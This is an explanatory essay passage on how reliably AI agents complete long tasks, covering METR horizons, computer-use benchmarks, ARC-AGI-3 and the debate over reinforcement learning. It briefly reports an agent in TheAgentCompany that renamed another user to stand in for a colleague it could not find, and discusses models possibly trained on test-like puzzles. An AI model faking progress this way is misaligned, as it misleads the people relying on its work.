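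Succeeding half the time is also a low standard for most work. The philosopher Toby Ord pointed out in 2025 that METR's early results roughly fit a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task, which is the same as the step calculation but with minutes instead of steps. If this pattern held, a model with a 16-hour horizon would succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about five hours, and 99 per cent of the time only on tasks of about 14 minutes. Ord also noticed that people's success seemed to fall more slowly on long tasks, possibly because they are better at correcting earlier mistakes. Newer models may not follow the same pattern.

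METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs, with clear instructions and results that a program can usually check. An office worker with a 16-hour assignment may have to find out what her manager wants, wait for a colleague's reply and decide when the work is good enough.

### Using a computer

Computer-use benchmarks test agents on ordinary software such as browsers and spreadsheets. OSWorld, which Tianbao Xie and colleagues introduced in 2024, has 369 tasks on working computers and usually checks whether the computer ends up in the right state. People completed about 72 per cent of the tasks, and the best model at the time completed 12 per cent. In March 2026 OpenAI reported 75 per cent for GPT-5.4 on OSWorld-Verified, a corrected version of the benchmark.

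Those scores count only completed tasks. Other scores include partial credit, which can make them much higher. Suppose a task has ten checkpoints and an agent has a 90 per cent chance of passing each one, independently of the others. Its average partial score will be 90 per cent, but it will complete the whole task only about 35 per cent of the time. Partly correct work may be of no use, as when an expense claim has one of its ten fields wrong.

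TheAgentCompany, a benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, has 175 tasks set in a simulated software company, where the agent uses websites, writes code and messages colleagues played by LLMs. In tests published in 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 30 per cent of the tasks and scored 39 per cent with partial credit. One agent could not find the colleague it was supposed to ask, so it renamed another user to match. The agent could use the chat program but failed to account for why it needed that particular colleague.

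Those models are now old. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as the world's best computer-use model. At the end of October 2026, PYMNTS's *Google Tops AI Smarts Ranking as OpenAI Slashes Prices* reported that, by OpenAI's account, the cheaper GPT-6.1 Terra does computer tasks more than three times as fast as Astra. On one of OpenAI's internal benchmarks, Terra's error rate was 16.7 per cent, compared with 53.6 per cent for its predecessor. Outsiders can't check results on an internal benchmark, and an error rate is a poor guide to reliability over a long job unless one knows how many errors the system repaired.

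### What the successes show about stored data

OpenAI attributes Astra to years of work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment (making a model do what people intend). Astra learned from recordings and then from its own attempts, so its results don't show what a system can learn from recordings alone.

Some of the progress may also come from practice on similar puzzles. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a developer could generate millions of puzzles like those in a test, have a model solve them, and train it on the solutions. The foundation suspects that this happened, deliberately or not, with its two earlier tests. In one of them, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think received a grid of numbers and referred in its reasoning to the colours the test assigns to those numbers, although the prompt mentioned neither the test nor the colours.

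Anthropic developed Claude Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 was public. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* considers it plausible, but unconfirmed, that reinforcement learning on similar games contributed to its high score. The article also reports that Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on Witness, a private set of puzzle games made by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a game built on common rules before its first move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 when a game combined rules in a less familiar way. Training on similar games can build real skill, but that skill may be narrower than the ARC-AGI-3 score suggests.

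### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches a model to do new things or only makes it do more reliably what it could already do after pretraining. Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after this training on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. They used a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, then

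pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

The trained models did better with one attempt at each problem, but the original models overtook them with many. Suppose the original model solves each of two problems 5 per cent of the time, while the trained model solves the first 90 per cent of the time and never solves the second. With one attempt at each problem, the original model's average success rate is 5 per cent and the trained model's is 45 per cent. With 100 attempts at each, the original model will almost certainly solve both problems, and the trained model only the first.

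Yue and colleagues also found that the original models could already produce the reasoning that the trained models used. They concluded that the training made good reasoning more likely without extending what the models could do. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's answers, did add new patterns of reasoning.

A 2025 result from Rulin Shao and colleagues points the same way. They trained a mathematical version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 by rewarding its answers at random. Its score on a mathematics test rose by about 21 points, compared with 29 when they rewarded correct answers. Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so most of that improvement must have come from abilities the model already had. Random rewards helped models from other families much less.

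One reply to Yue and colleagues is that pass@k counts lucky guesses as successes. Also in 2025, Xumeng Wen and colleagues gave credit only if both the answer and the reasoning were correct. By that measure, the trained models kept their advantage on difficult mathematics problems even with many attempts.

A second reply is that the training was too short or too narrow. Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on a wide range of tasks. It learned to solve some problems that the original model failed no matter how many attempts it made. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also argues that reinforcement learning can take a model beyond its original abilities if the training follows a curriculum, a planned order of problems.

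The evidence best fits the view that short further training on familiar kinds of problems mostly draws out what a model learned in pretraining, while longer and more varied training can add something new. Testing this requires comparing the model before and after the further training. Nobody outside the leading companies can do that for a model like Astra, so most of the evidence comes from small open models.

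The distinction matters less for long tasks, though. A model that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time will complete a task of 100 dependent steps about once in 38,000 attempts. If reinforcement learning raises its reliability to 99.9 per cent per step, it will succeed about nine times out of ten. Training would then make the model able to complete the whole task, even though it could already do each step.

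### The case for learning from experience

David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on the Go program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, who won a Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, think stored human data will become much less important. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that such data can't take a system far beyond what people already know, and that developers are rapidly using up the best of it in mathematics, programming and science. They want agents that learn continuously over months or years from the results of their own actions. They want rewards to be based on real-world outcomes, such as exam results or measured carbon dioxide levels, and not only on a person's opinion of a proposed action.

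One of their examples is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that proves mathematical theorems. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated around 100 million more by reinforcement learning, with a program checking each step.

Sutton went further in a September 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, where he argued that an LLM learns to predict what a person would say, not what will happen, and has no goal in the world that could make one action better than another. An agent that expects a cup to be light and finds it heavy can learn from the mistake, but an LLM in ordinary use doesn't learn from such surprises.

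The second point is stronger than the first, because predicting what people say can also teach a network about events. ARC-AGI-3 shows how much a system loses when it can't keep what it has just learned. An agent's notes and summaries help during a task, but they are a limited substitute for lasting learning.

The usual answer to Sutton is that pretraining makes learning from experience feasible. Suppose an agent gets a reward only after 20 correct choices in a row, with ten options each time. An agent that chooses at random will succeed about once in 10²⁰ attempts, so it will practically never receive a reward to learn from. If it has learned enough from stored data to choose correctly 80 per cent of the time, it will succeed about once in 87 attempts, and reinforcement learning can begin.

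The designers of ARC-AGI-3 tested their games against random play. In one game, random key presses win the easy first level once in 355 attempts. For later levels, the designers required that a million random steps produce no win. Zhu argues more generally that learning from scratch may require too many resources to be practical, especially where an agent can't start again after a failure. Li and colleagues found that reinforcement learning worked better in their text environments if the agent had first learned to predict how the environment would respond.

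The best counterexample is AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo that in 2017 learned Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself, without any human games. But it had the exact rules, could play millions of games quickly, and always found out who had won. Animals also start with a great deal from evolution before they learn anything, as Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, pointed out in a 2025 reply to Sutton. He described pretraining as a crude way to give a machine a similar start.

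Both sides can cite AlphaProof as evidence, since it needed human proofs to get started but generated most of its own training data. Its success also depended on a program that could check any proof immediately. Tests check computer programs in a similar way, though less completely, which helps explain why agents have improved so much at software. Much of the human world has no such check. Li and colleagues describe an "experience bottleneck", because realistic environments are hard to build in large numbers and cover only part of what an agent will meet. An agent can attempt the same programming problem a thousand times in an afternoon, but it can't replay a quarrel between two colleagues to find out which apology works.
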